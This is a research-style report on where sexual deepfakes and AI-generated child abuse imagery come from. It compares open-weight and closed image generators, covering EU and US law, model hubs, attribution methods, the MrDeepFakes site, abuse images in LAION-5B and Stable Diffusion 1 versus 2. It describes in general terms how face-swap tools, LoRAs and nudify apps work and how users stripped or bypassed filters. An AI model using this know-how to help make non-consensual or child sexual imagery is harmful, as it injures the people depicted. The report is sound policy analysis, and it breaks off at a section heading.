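# Where harmful synthetic imagery came from: open-weight and closed image generators compared

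## How image generators are released, and how an image can be traced to one

Sexual deepfakes are pictures or videos in which software has placed a real person in a sexual scene that never happened. They came to public notice in December 2017, when Reddit users posted face-swapped nudes of female celebrities. From 2022, AI image generators made them far quicker to produce, and offenders also used these generators to make sexual images of children. Anyone can download some generators and run them at home, while others run only on a company's servers, where the company can refuse a request. Much safety policy now depends on how much of the harmful material came from each kind.

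A company can check requests to its own service, but not requests to a copy of a model running on someone else's computer. If downloaded models made most of the harmful imagery, rules for services will affect little of it, and prevention depends mainly on what developers do before publishing a model. If company services made a large share, ordinary filters could reduce that share quickly.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, the bloc's main AI law, to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the ban if such imagery is the system's purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant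 technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This wording leaves unclear whether adding a small downloaded file to an open model is a "significant" modification, which is the main question for developers of open models. While the ban was still a draft, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that it could go too far on open-source AI.

American law is patchier. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and finds that five explicitly target technology actors, while the great majority target individuals. Minnesota passed a further law in May 2026 against websites and apps that "nudify" photographs, but the paper interprets it as not covering the underlying models.

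### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Nearly all of these generators are diffusion models. Developers train one on a huge collection of captioned pictures. They add random noise to a picture and adjust the model until it can predict the noise and remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until a picture remains. The user's written prompt guides those steps. Software splits the prompt into small units called tokens, and the model matches them to shapes, colours and textures that went with similar words in training, as Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) explain in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

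Because the model learns patterns from its training data, it can combine things that never appeared together there. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that a model trained on harmless pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to merge the two, even if its training set held no abuse imagery. Some training sets did hold such imagery. Researchers found links to it in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images used to train early versions of the Stable Diffusion generator.

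Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, and anyone who has that file has the model. The public can download an open-weight model's file, run it privately and alter it. Many writers call these models "open-source". A closed model's file stays on the servers of its owner or a partner, and users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets other software connect to it.

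A few more terms come up constantly:

- A base model is the general-purpose model that specialised versions start from.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller set of examples, to change what it produces.
- A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, often a fine-tuned version that someone shares.
- A LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a small add-on file. It leaves the base model's own weights alone and pushes the output toward a particular person, style or act.

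LoRAs matter most for the abuse of real people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds child abuse imagery online and works to remove it, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that a few dozen pictures and an ordinary home computer are enough to train one. A LoRA works only with a particular type of base model, so researchers can also use a collection of shared LoRAs to estimate roughly which base models people are running.

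Diffusion models can edit existing photographs as well as generate new images. In inpainting, the model repaints one region of a photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. Undressing edits usually work this way, so most of the finished picture still comes from a camera, which makes it hard to identify the model used.

### From developer to user

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain for open-weight models. A developer publishes a base model on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people upload and download models. Other people download it, fine-tune it and upload their versions, which others modify again. App builders put a simple interface on top. Most people use the model only through such an app, though anyone with some technical skill can download it directly from the hub.

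The developer of an open-weight model has the most power over it before release and almost none afterwards. Before release, the developer picks the training data, runs the tests and decides whether to publish the model. Afterwards, it cannot see what people make with the model or recall it. Users can switch off a filter shipped with the model by making a small change to the code. Only a model-level safeguard, such as the absence of sexual images from the training data, is built into the trained model itself, and determined users can undo even that by fine-tuning.

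A hub's operators can see what people upload, how they describe it and how often others download it. They can refuse or delete a model, but they can't see what happens on computers that already have a copy. Deleted models also tend to remain available elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face after Civitai had banned them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) traced the sexual models that members of one public message board linked to. Nearly all the links led to a single archive site. Of the models there, 63 percent had disappeared at least once from the hub that first hosted them but were still downloadable.

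Hubs sometimes run models too. Hugging Face's "Spaces" feature lets visitors use a hosted model in their browser without installing anything, according to a letter Senator Maggie Hassan sent the company (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, 2026). Researchers at the nonprofit AI Forensics gave an AI-generated picture of a person to the nine top-ranked image-editing models on Spaces, and seven returned an undressed version (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Like any online service, the host could check both the upload and the result, but only 3 percent of the Spaces in the audit had any moderation of outputs, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

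Only the people who modify a model know exactly which pictures they trained it on, until they publish that information. App operators see the uploaded photograph, the result and usually the payment. They also know which model they run, but the operators of nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, do not disclose it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 nudify services as built on open-source models. That is plausible, but a year later Ding and colleagues knew of no study of the link between nudify apps and particular models.

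With a closed model, one company handles most of this chain. It can see the prompts, uploads, outputs and accounts, and it can change the rules quickly, but a change has to cover every place where people can use the model. When X limited the image tool of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to paying subscribers in January 2026, free users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and mobile app.

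### Open or closed, guarded or not

Image generators differ in whether their weights are public and whether they have effective safeguards against abusive output. These two properties vary independently, and there is a well-known model for each of the four combinations.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed weights** | Grok Imagine (xAI) | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) |
| **Open weights** | Stable Diffusion 1 (Stability AI) | Stable Diffusion 2 (Stability AI) |

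OpenAI removed sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, and screened the finished pictures. Researchers later got some sexual content past these checks, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Grok Imagine is also closed, but xAI deliberately allowed it to make sexual video, and in late December 2025 users made very large numbers of sexualised images of real women and girls with Grok's image editing. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 with a usage licence and a filter that users could remove. It removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and people who wanted such images largely avoided that version.

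The standard for "strong" differs slightly between the two rows. A closed model can qualify for the right-hand column through service filters, which are the checks its operator runs on requests, uploads and outputs. An open-weight model can qualify only through model-level safeguards, because service filters don't affect anyone who runs a private copy.

Some closed image generators have no working filter (the top-left box of the table), but debates about release often compare open models only with filtered APIs. Anyone who relies on that comparison will either overlook the closed services that produced abusive images or attribute those images to open models.

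It also confuses the type of model with the place where it runs. The Internet Watch Foundation stresses that "cloud-based" describes how a model is deployed, not whether it is open or closed. An open-weight model on a nudify app's rented server is a cloud service as far as the user can tell. A count based on the model's weights would classify the resulting image as open-weight, while a count based on how the user accessed the model would classify it under online services. Both counts are legitimate, and they can give very different totals. They also suggest different remedies, because the app's operator could quickly start blocking such requests, while the model's developer has no way to block them.

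### What the counts include

Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means sexual images of a real person that someone made or shared without that person's consent. AI CSAM is child sexual abuse material that AI generated or altered. It ranges from wholly synthetic scenes to edited photographs of real children. Legal definitions vary by country and can be narrower or wider than these, which affects the totals.

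In Britain, AI CSAM is illegal however it was made and whether or not it looks real. American federal law treats an image of a real child as child abuse material but leaves wholly synthetic images to obscenity law, and one district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of such images. The same collection can therefore produce different counts of illegal images in the two countries. Even under one country's law, many of the images analysts assess may not be classed as illegal. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated explicit images on one dark-web forum in a month, and its analysts classed 27 percent of those they assessed as illegal under UK law.

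For images of adults, the main legal distinction is between making an image and spreading it. The US federal Take It Down Act covers distribution, so counts based on it exclude fakes that their makers never post. The EU ban covers generation but exempts edits that do not increase the exposure of "intimate parts", so some of the bikini pictures in published counts of Grok's output may fall outside it.

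Researchers often avoid having to determine consent by counting NSFW content, meaning sexual or nude material in general, much of it lawful. Kamachee and colleagues do this openly, assuming that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for NCII. That seems reasonable for ranking open models against each other, but it is much less reliable for estimating how many victims each model accounts for.

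### Evidence of where an image came from

Most abusive images found online carry no reliable mark of the model that made them. The closest thing to one is metadata, descriptive information stored in the file, which in some cases lists the model, software and LoRAs used. Internet Watch Foundation analysts sometimes find such lists, but anyone can remove them. According to *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026), generators typically embed no meaningful information in the first place, and cloud services may remove whatever could identify a user.

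Commercial services have begun to mark more of their output, partly because EU law has required machine-readable marks since August 2026, with a grace period for older systems that ended on 2 December. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the marks survive on social media. In September 2026 the researchers made 17 harmless files with ten popular tools, and 15 of the files carried detectable signals. When they posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads as AI-made. Copies downloaded afterwards had lost most of the original signals, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read. Counts based on metadata therefore over-represent careless users, and from now on will probably over-represent the large commercial services too. They miss people who run a model at home and want no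 mark.

If an image has no label, software can search its pixels for statistical traces of the generator. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) reports that promising methods of this kind do well on clean files but lose accuracy after the compression and noise of ordinary sharing. New generators also cause errors. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), a basic classifier for identifying images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 distinguished them well from images by the other generators in its training data, but often failed to do so for generators that were not in that data.

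Those weaknesses also affect the most direct evidence available, which comes from collecting a sample of abusive images and attributing each to a model. Cui and colleagues did this with posts from the message board they studied, covering 41 days in early 2026. They identified 24,105 sexual fakes and used a commercial detector to find the most likely source of every video and every fully synthetic image. The detector attributed 42.4 percent of those images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

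The image figure leaves out 2,363 undressing edits, which detectors tend to misclassify as real photographs. Of all 15,902 images, the detector tied about 5,700, or 36 percent, to Stable Diffusion. The researchers also accepted the detector's top guess each time, and the earlier study they cite in its favour tested whether it could tell AI images from real ones, not whether it could name the generator. Members of the board they chose post requests, and volunteers fill them using their own models and hardware, so open-weight tools would dominate there even if they were rare elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they did not cover nudify services or private groups.

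Forum talk leans the same way, but more strongly. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate AI CSAM. Its analysts saw members of dark-web forums warn each other off cloud services for fear of surveillance, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. A forum with that rule will contain a lot of talk about open-weight models. Forum talk also over-represents careful, technically keen offenders who like to discuss their methods, and it doesn't cover the teenager who used a phone app once.

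Hub listings and download counts are popular measures partly because they are easy to collect. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used the public metadata of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai to measure how accessible deepfake generators had become. Such data are strong evidence of availability, but they are incomplete evidence of where images came from, because a closed model has no download page and is missing from the counts whatever its users make with it. Download counts also don't measure how many images were made, since one copy may produce none or thousands.

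Company reports err in the opposite direction. Online firms report suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues cite these figures and note that they cover not only abuse images but also other things, such as grooming guides and the use of nudify apps. Diligent companies look worse than lax ones because they report more. A firm can report only what crosses its servers, so images made with an offline model produce no report unless the user later uploads them.

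Court records can identify the model very precisely, because investigators who seize a computer may find the model itself on the disk. But the records cover only people who were caught, many of them because a company reported them or because they shared files, so the sample is skewed by how they were caught. Court papers may also never mention the model, because a prosecutor has to prove what the image shows and who made it, and which model produced it often does not matter to the charge.

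Leaked databases come from operators who left their storage open to outsiders. A leak can give a nearly complete record of one service, with prompts, uploads and results together. But leaked data over-represents the operators with the worst security, and it may not identify the model. A log of requests also mixes what people asked for with what they got. AI Forensics lawfully obtained a request log that measures only demand, by putting up its own image-editing page on Hugging Face that generated nothing. Engadget reported that the page received 1,081 submissions within a week and that 73 percent of them were sexual, though the page carried no adult label.

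## Face-swap software and the MrDeepFakes site

Before general image generators arrived in 2022, people made sexual deepfake videos with software that put one person's face on another's body in an existing film. The technique spread from a single Reddit forum, which a user called "deepfakes" opened on 2 November 2017 and Reddit removed on 7 February 2018 (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019, *The State of Deepfakes*). The user had built his method with open-source software. In January 2018 another Reddit user posted FakeApp, a program that made the method far easier to use, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*.

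By then the original code was free for anyone to copy. It was posted on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, where other programmers improved it. In 2019 most amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight GitHub repositories, all of them versions of the original, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

The best-known tool was DeepFaceLab, which its developers put online in 2018. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, called it the dominant face-swapping framework. The program cuts out and aligns the faces from two videos, one of the target and one of the performer, then trains a neural network on both. The network has a shared encoder, which reduces each picture to a compact description, and a separate decoder for each person, which rebuilds that person's face from the description. To make the swap, the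 program runs the performer's face through the encoder and then the target's decoder. This produces the target's face with the performer's expression, which the program blends into the original frame of the performer's video.

A network trained this way works for one pair of faces, so each new target generally meant collecting new pictures and training again. This is why the number of available photographs mattered so much.

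DeepFaceLab's developer had no objection to sexual use. Petrov and colleagues defended publication by writing that "the best defense is a good offense." They argued that the public should learn how fakes are made and that detection researchers needed good examples.

### The first counts

Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company in Amsterdam, carried out the first major survey of deepfake videos. In June and July 2019 its researchers found 14,678 online, up from 7,964 the previous December, and classed 96 percent as pornographic. They found specialist deepfake sites through Google and forum links, and searched the ten busiest ordinary porn sites for the word "deepfake". The specialist sites held 13,254 of the videos.

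The 96 percent figure depends heavily on where Ajder and colleagues looked. For harmless videos, they relied mainly on YouTube channels devoted to deepfakes, so they didn't count face-swaps on ordinary channels. They also largely skipped the dark web and sites in other languages. Two of the porn sites may have carried some fakes made without AI, which the researchers also counted.

They reported that everyone in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman and that 99 percent worked in entertainment. The figure for entertainers is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers took names from the videos' pages and titles and looked up their professions in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers notable people. A private woman would rarely have had an entry, and whoever made a video of her had little reason to put her name in the title.

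Within weeks of the first celebrity videos, the news site Motherboard found people using photographs scraped from social media to make videos of women they knew, according to Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) describes one such woman, in her 40s, whom a Washington Post reporter later traced. Someone had posted 491 photographs of her face to a deepfake site and offered to pay for a video, which members delivered two days later. Several makers told the reporter that the going rate was about $20.

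### DeepNude and the Telegram bot

DeepNude, a program for Windows and Linux that went online on 23 June 2019, removed most of that work. The user gave it one photograph of a clothed woman, and 30 seconds later it returned a fake nude image of her. Its makers had trained it on pictures of women, so it needed no further training for each target. It did not work on men. The free version put a large watermark on the result, which a $50 licence reduced to a small label reading "fake".

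Motherboard wrote about the program on 27 June. The resulting traffic knocked the website offline within a day, and the creators withdrew the program, saying the world was not ready for it. In July they sold the business to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. Their sales listing claimed 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June, though as sellers they had reason to inflate these numbers. Meanwhile, other people repackaged the software and shared it on code repositories and torrent sites, and two new paid services offered what they called an improved version.

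DeepNude was a commercial product, and its creators did not intend to release an open model. But customers had working copies on their own computers, and outsiders reverse-engineered the software. After that, its creators could not recall it, just as developers cannot recall published weights.

Less than three weeks after DeepNude's launch, an undressing bot appeared on the messaging service Telegram. It probably ran an open-source version of DeepNude, according to *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020), a study for the same company under its new name, Sensity. The bot ran on its own servers, so a user needed only a phone and one photograph, and basic use was free.

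The study's main figure is 104,852 women targeted by the end of July 2020. The researchers counted altered photographs in two public channels, so they could have counted the same woman more than once. However, most of the bot's output probably never reached those channels. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea A Telegram Network Is Sharing Fake* reported that users had uploaded photographs of more than 680,000 women.

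The figure of 70 percent of targets being private individuals comes from the same study and is based on a poll of anonymous users on the bot's main channel. In that poll, 16 percent said they were after celebrities. The poll is weak evidence, but the researchers also looked at the posted images and found that most showed private individuals. A few appeared to show children.

### The MrDeepFakes marketplace

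MrDeepFakes opened about a week after Reddit's ban and became the largest open community for sexual deepfakes. It combined a video site with a forum where people asked for custom work and taught each other the software. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views on the site's public pages in October and November 2023. That was nearly three times as many videos as Deeptrace had found on the whole open web four years earlier. The site's growth had picked up in 2021, the year before Stable Diffusion came out.

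Of the more than 600,000 profiles registered on MrDeepFakes, only 1,880 had uploaded a video, and 657 of those accounted for over 95 percent of the collection.

The videos named 3,803 people. The researchers examined the 1,942 who appeared most often and found that 95.3 percent were women and more than half were actors. Just over a third were American and 11 percent Korean. The site's rules allowed only celebrities with at least 100,000 or 200,000 followers, depending on the platform. But 271 of the 1,942 (14 percent) fell far below that, and 29 had no online presence. Two uploaders had put 38 little-known Guatemalan newscasters into more than 300 videos. The share of obscure victims may well be higher, because the researchers checked only the half who appeared most often.

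Han and colleagues found only 58 posts with a usable price among 830 paid requests and their replies, because most haggling happened in private. The average price was $87.50. The lowest was an offer of a one-minute video for $1. The highest, $1,500, was a moderator's guess at what a film-effects artist would charge for a scene that AI couldn't produce. Another moderator, who also sold videos, warned buyers against anything under $50.

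Most makers used DeepFaceLab or a rival called FaceSwap, both free and open-source. This finding comes from makers' forum posts, as the researchers downloaded no videos. FaceSwap's developers refused to help with sexual uses, and members preferred DeepFaceLab partly for that reason. DeepFaceLab's creator appeared to be an active member of the forum, with a "Developer" badge.

The forum's guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face, in varied light and from many angles. Members freely shared ready-made collections of pictures of well-known women, but new collections were much harder to get. Of 326 threads that asked for one, 8 percent received a link to any files. Half of all threads in the sections on sexual videos were about technical problems.

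Easier tools were arriving by the time of the crawl. Of the 141 GitHub repositories that members linked to, 17 held software that needed little data, in some cases a single picture. One of these, Roop, had a filter to block sexual output. Nine of the repositories were modified copies of Roop, and seven of those bypassed the filter. One buyer, who had apparently commissioned a video of a partner, said it was made from "just a few photos" and arrived within a week.

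More than a year after Stable Diffusion's release, its section on the MrDeepFakes forum held only 82 of the forum's 8,198 threads. But the site focused mainly on video, which Stable Diffusion did not generate, so the thread count is weak evidence of what people were using for still images.

Deepfake makers had some trouble with the companies whose services they used. In May 2022 Google banned training deepfakes on Colab, its free cloud-computing service, but MrDeepFakes members soon shared ways around the ban. GitHub disabled DeepFaceLab's repository in August 2024, six years after the code appeared. Han and colleagues thought such measures made deepfakes hard enough to produce that some less capable makers were deterred, but their evidence was anecdotal.

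### The closure in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 a notice replaced the site, saying that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week before, as NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) noted. Nobody has confirmed a link between the two events, though many people have connected them. The provider's name and reasons were still unknown when 404 Media published *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. That article also mentions that the German magazine Der Spiegel had said in January that it had identified the operator, which may have been another source of pressure.

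The best evidence on what followed the new law and the closure comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They used activity in the ordinary porn sections of three other forums to predict how busy the sections for sexual fakes would have been without those two events. On one forum, the fakes section had about 737 more posts a week than predicted, and 111 more newly active contributors. On another, the category for AI-generated material rose by about 103 posts a week, while the categories for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. Activity also rose on the third, a board where people post requests, but an outage just before the vote makes that result less certain.

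Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this as activity moving from MrDeepFakes to the other forums. They counted posts but did not track users, so they could not show that the newcomers had come from MrDeepFakes. On the first forum, the rise began in March, well before the closure. AI video generators were also improving quickly in 2025. Better tools would have increased posting in the sections for AI fakes but not in those for ordinary porn, which is the same pattern this study would find if displaced users had arrived. The safer conclusion is that the closure did not reduce activity on these three forums.

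The trade in custom work is harder to trace. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of the freelance site Fiverr, identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content, and three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. That timing is consistent with a move from MrDeepFakes, but many of the sellers were serving people who run OnlyFans accounts, and no evidence links them to the old site.

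The tools had also changed. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied two large discussion sites between June and November 2025. Members of one shared 156 LoRAs of female celebrities, and members of the other posted links to 54 commercial nudify apps.

### Who could be a victim before 2022

There is a reasonable case that later open-weight models added little, because free software with no restrictions was already available in 2018. DeepFaceLab had no safeguards to remove. A man with $20 and a few hundred photographs of a colleague could get a face-swapped video of her. The Telegram bot, which was available three years before Stable Diffusion, required only one photograph and no skill.

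The victims changed when synthetic imagery took less effort to make. Most people depicted on MrDeepFakes, where a good video required thousands of pictures, were well known, while most of those depicted using the bot were private individuals. Some of this difference comes from the site's celebrity rule and its public audience, who wanted faces they recognised. These factors can't explain all of it, because moderators hardly enforced the rule, and Han and colleagues suspected that requests for new face collections failed because of the labour involved.

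So lower effort probably did widen the range of victims. For nude still images, though, much of that widening came in 2019 with DeepNude and its copies and can't be attributed to Stable Diffusion. Later models allowed users to make more kinds of images. DeepNude could only return the same photograph without the clothes. Kamachee and colleagues explain that DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from September 2022, could teach an image model a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures, after which users could place that person in any scene they described.

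Any estimate of what later models added needs separate baselines for photographs and videos. Before those models, a free bot could already make a fake nude photograph of a private woman from one picture. Making an explicit video of her required hundreds of pictures and either paying someone to make it or learning the software.

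## Stable Diffusion 1 and 2: the effect of removing sexual images from training data

Comparing three image generators released in 2022 is the nearest thing to a test of whether developers can prevent sexual misuse by keeping sexual images out of the training data. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was closed and trained on filtered data. Stability AI released both versions of Stable Diffusion with open weights, but removed adult content from the training data only for the second. People made tens of thousands of sexual models from version 1 and fewer than 200 from version 2. However, they also made very few harmless models from version 2, so the filter can't be the only reason for the difference.

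### The three releases

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Before training it, the company ran classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned images and removed those flagged as showing graphic violence or sex. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even though they would also flag many acceptable ones. OpenAI explained that it could train a model on more data later, but that removing something the model had already learned would be much harder. The filters removed about 5 percent of the images, and most of those removed broke no rule.

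OpenAI also tested the effect of filtering by training one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data, with the same settings. When prompted for explicit content, the second copy generally produced less of it. This is cleaner evidence than any comparison of released models, because only the data differed. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the reduction or any test of whether fine-tuning could reverse it.

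As a side effect, OpenAI's filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent, perhaps because web images more often show women in sexualised contexts. OpenAI largely corrected this imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

Early misuse figures for DALL-E 2 were low. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system flagged 0.05 percent of the first three million images as possible violations of its content rules, and reviewers confirmed 30 percent of those, or about 450 images. This count covers every kind of violation but excludes any the system failed to flag. The data filter was also only one of several protections. OpenAI also ran filters on the service, suspended accounts and, at that stage, avoided photorealistic faces altogether.

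Stable Diffusion 1 followed in August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists two protections: a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a classifier that removed unwanted images after the model generated them. The classifier was on by default, but the announcement said its parameters "can be readily adjusted". Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that Stability AI had tested the model for intimate fakes before release.

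Early sexual misuse of version 1 mostly involved celebrities, then spread to private individuals once DreamBooth and simpler interfaces arrived. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company ActiveFence that the number of discussion threads about making fake intimate images of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023. The timing fits this account, but the estimate doesn't show which software people used, and undressing tools were already available before 2022.

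Stability AI released version 2 in November, about three months after version 1. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said he had removed sexual images to protect against child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, arguing that one or the other had to be removed.

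The company trained version 2 from scratch, so nothing carried over from version 1. The training images came from LAION-5B, whose makers had used a classifier to score each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*, the cutoff for version 2 was 0.1. This was very strict, since LAION-5B's makers judged, when they later produced a safer edition of the dataset, that a cutoff of 0.45 would remove most of the sexual images.

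### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B consists of web links to images, with captions and scores, so anyone training a model on it has to download the images. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the list, had tried to filter out child abuse material using keywords and its own classifier.

David Thiel showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that this had not worked. He was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. He could not legally search for abuse images to view, so his team used fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a picture. He described the method to Hendrix in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

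The team began with images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. It sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, then checked the matches. The team next searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. PhotoDNA can recognise only known images, so the team ran the remaining candidates through a classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre. It also compared the exact file fingerprints in LAION's own records with a list from NCMEC.

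The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel thought the real total was higher, because about 30 percent of the links he checked no longer worked. His "gut feeling" was that it was two to five times as high.

LAION (2024) disagreed. It compared its dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, as well as Thiel's. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008, and called this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That is a reasonable limit for known material still downloadable in 2024, but Stable Diffusion could have learned from more, because its developers had downloaded their images by 2022, when more of the links worked. Lists of known images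 also omit any that nobody has reported.

However, Stability AI trained mainly on the part of the dataset with English captions, which contained only 788 of the 1,714 entries that matched Thiel's fingerprints. It is therefore unclear how many abuse images went into version 1, though they were certainly a tiny fraction of its training data.

Thiel wrote in his report, as quoted by 404 Media, that these images probably had some influence on the model and that repeated copies could reinforce the images of particular victims. But he did not conclude that they gave the model its ability to make abuse material. The model had learned about children and sexual activity separately and could already combine them, so deleting a few thousand links would have left most of the problem.

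Removing adult content, as Stability AI did for version 2, addresses that larger problem. It would also have removed nearly all the abuse images that researchers later identified. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99, well above version 2's cutoff.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In August 2024 it released two cleaned editions to people who apply for access. Both exclude the matched links, and the stricter one also leaves out most sexual images, a step that removed about 3 percent of the original entries.

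The models stayed online for longer. Thiel's report had called for ending distribution of models built on version 1.5, a later release in the version 1 series, unless they had safety measures. At the end of 2023, he knew of no host that had removed one. In August 2024, Hugging Face users were still downloading version 1.5 more than six million times a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

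At the end of that month Runway, which had created version 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, removed it from Hugging Face. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of code it no longer maintained. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Civitai still hosted the model and hundreds of its derivatives, and three months later Partnership on AI (2024) described models based on it as still the most popular tool among dark-web offenders.

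Open models do not necessarily have dirtier training data than closed ones. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI said it did not use LAION, while Google had trained its Imagen generator on a LAION dataset and decided in 2022 not to release the generator after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem to varying degrees. He could investigate Stable Diffusion's training data because LAION had published its list.

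### What people built on each version

Kamachee and colleagues published the main comparison of the two versions in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They searched Civitai for models built on each version and for images tagged "nsfw", "nude" or "naked". The figures below for ordinary models were calculated from ratios in their paper, which does not give the figures themselves.

| On Civitai | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 divided by version 2 |
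|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| NSFW models per ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary models (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | 81 |
| Hits for the three search terms | more than 179,345 | 128 | more than 1,401 |

Kamachee and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that filtering training data works. However, the 199-fold gap in NSFW models reflects both the filter and version 2's general lack of popularity.

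The ratios can separate the two, at least arithmetically. Dividing 37,075 by 0.49 gives about 75,700 ordinary models for version 1, and dividing 186 by 0.20 gives 930 for version 2. People therefore made about 81 times as many ordinary models from version 1 as from version 2. A generator that hardly anyone used would have had few sexual derivatives even with unfiltered data. The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 199, so sexual use fell about 2.4 times further than ordinary use.

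About a third of the version 1 models were NSFW, compared with a sixth of the version 2 models. With the same proportion as version 1, version 2 would have had about 456 NSFW models alongside its 930 ordinary ones, instead of 186. That is a difference of about 270 models, while the whole gap between the versions is nearly 37,000.

The search hits are harder to interpret. The total adds up results for three words, so an image with all three tags counts three times. One version 1 search also reached Civitai's display limit of 100,000 results, so the real gap is probably larger than 1,401-fold. But the hits can't be corrected for popularity in the same way, because the paper gives no count of ordinary images. They still suggest that the few NSFW models for version 2 got little use, with less than one hit per model, compared with almost five per NSFW model based on version 1.

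All these figures cover public activity on a single hub. They also measure NSFW content rather than NCII, so a 2.4-fold shift in NSFW models may not mean an equal shift in fakes of real women.

### Why version 2 was unpopular

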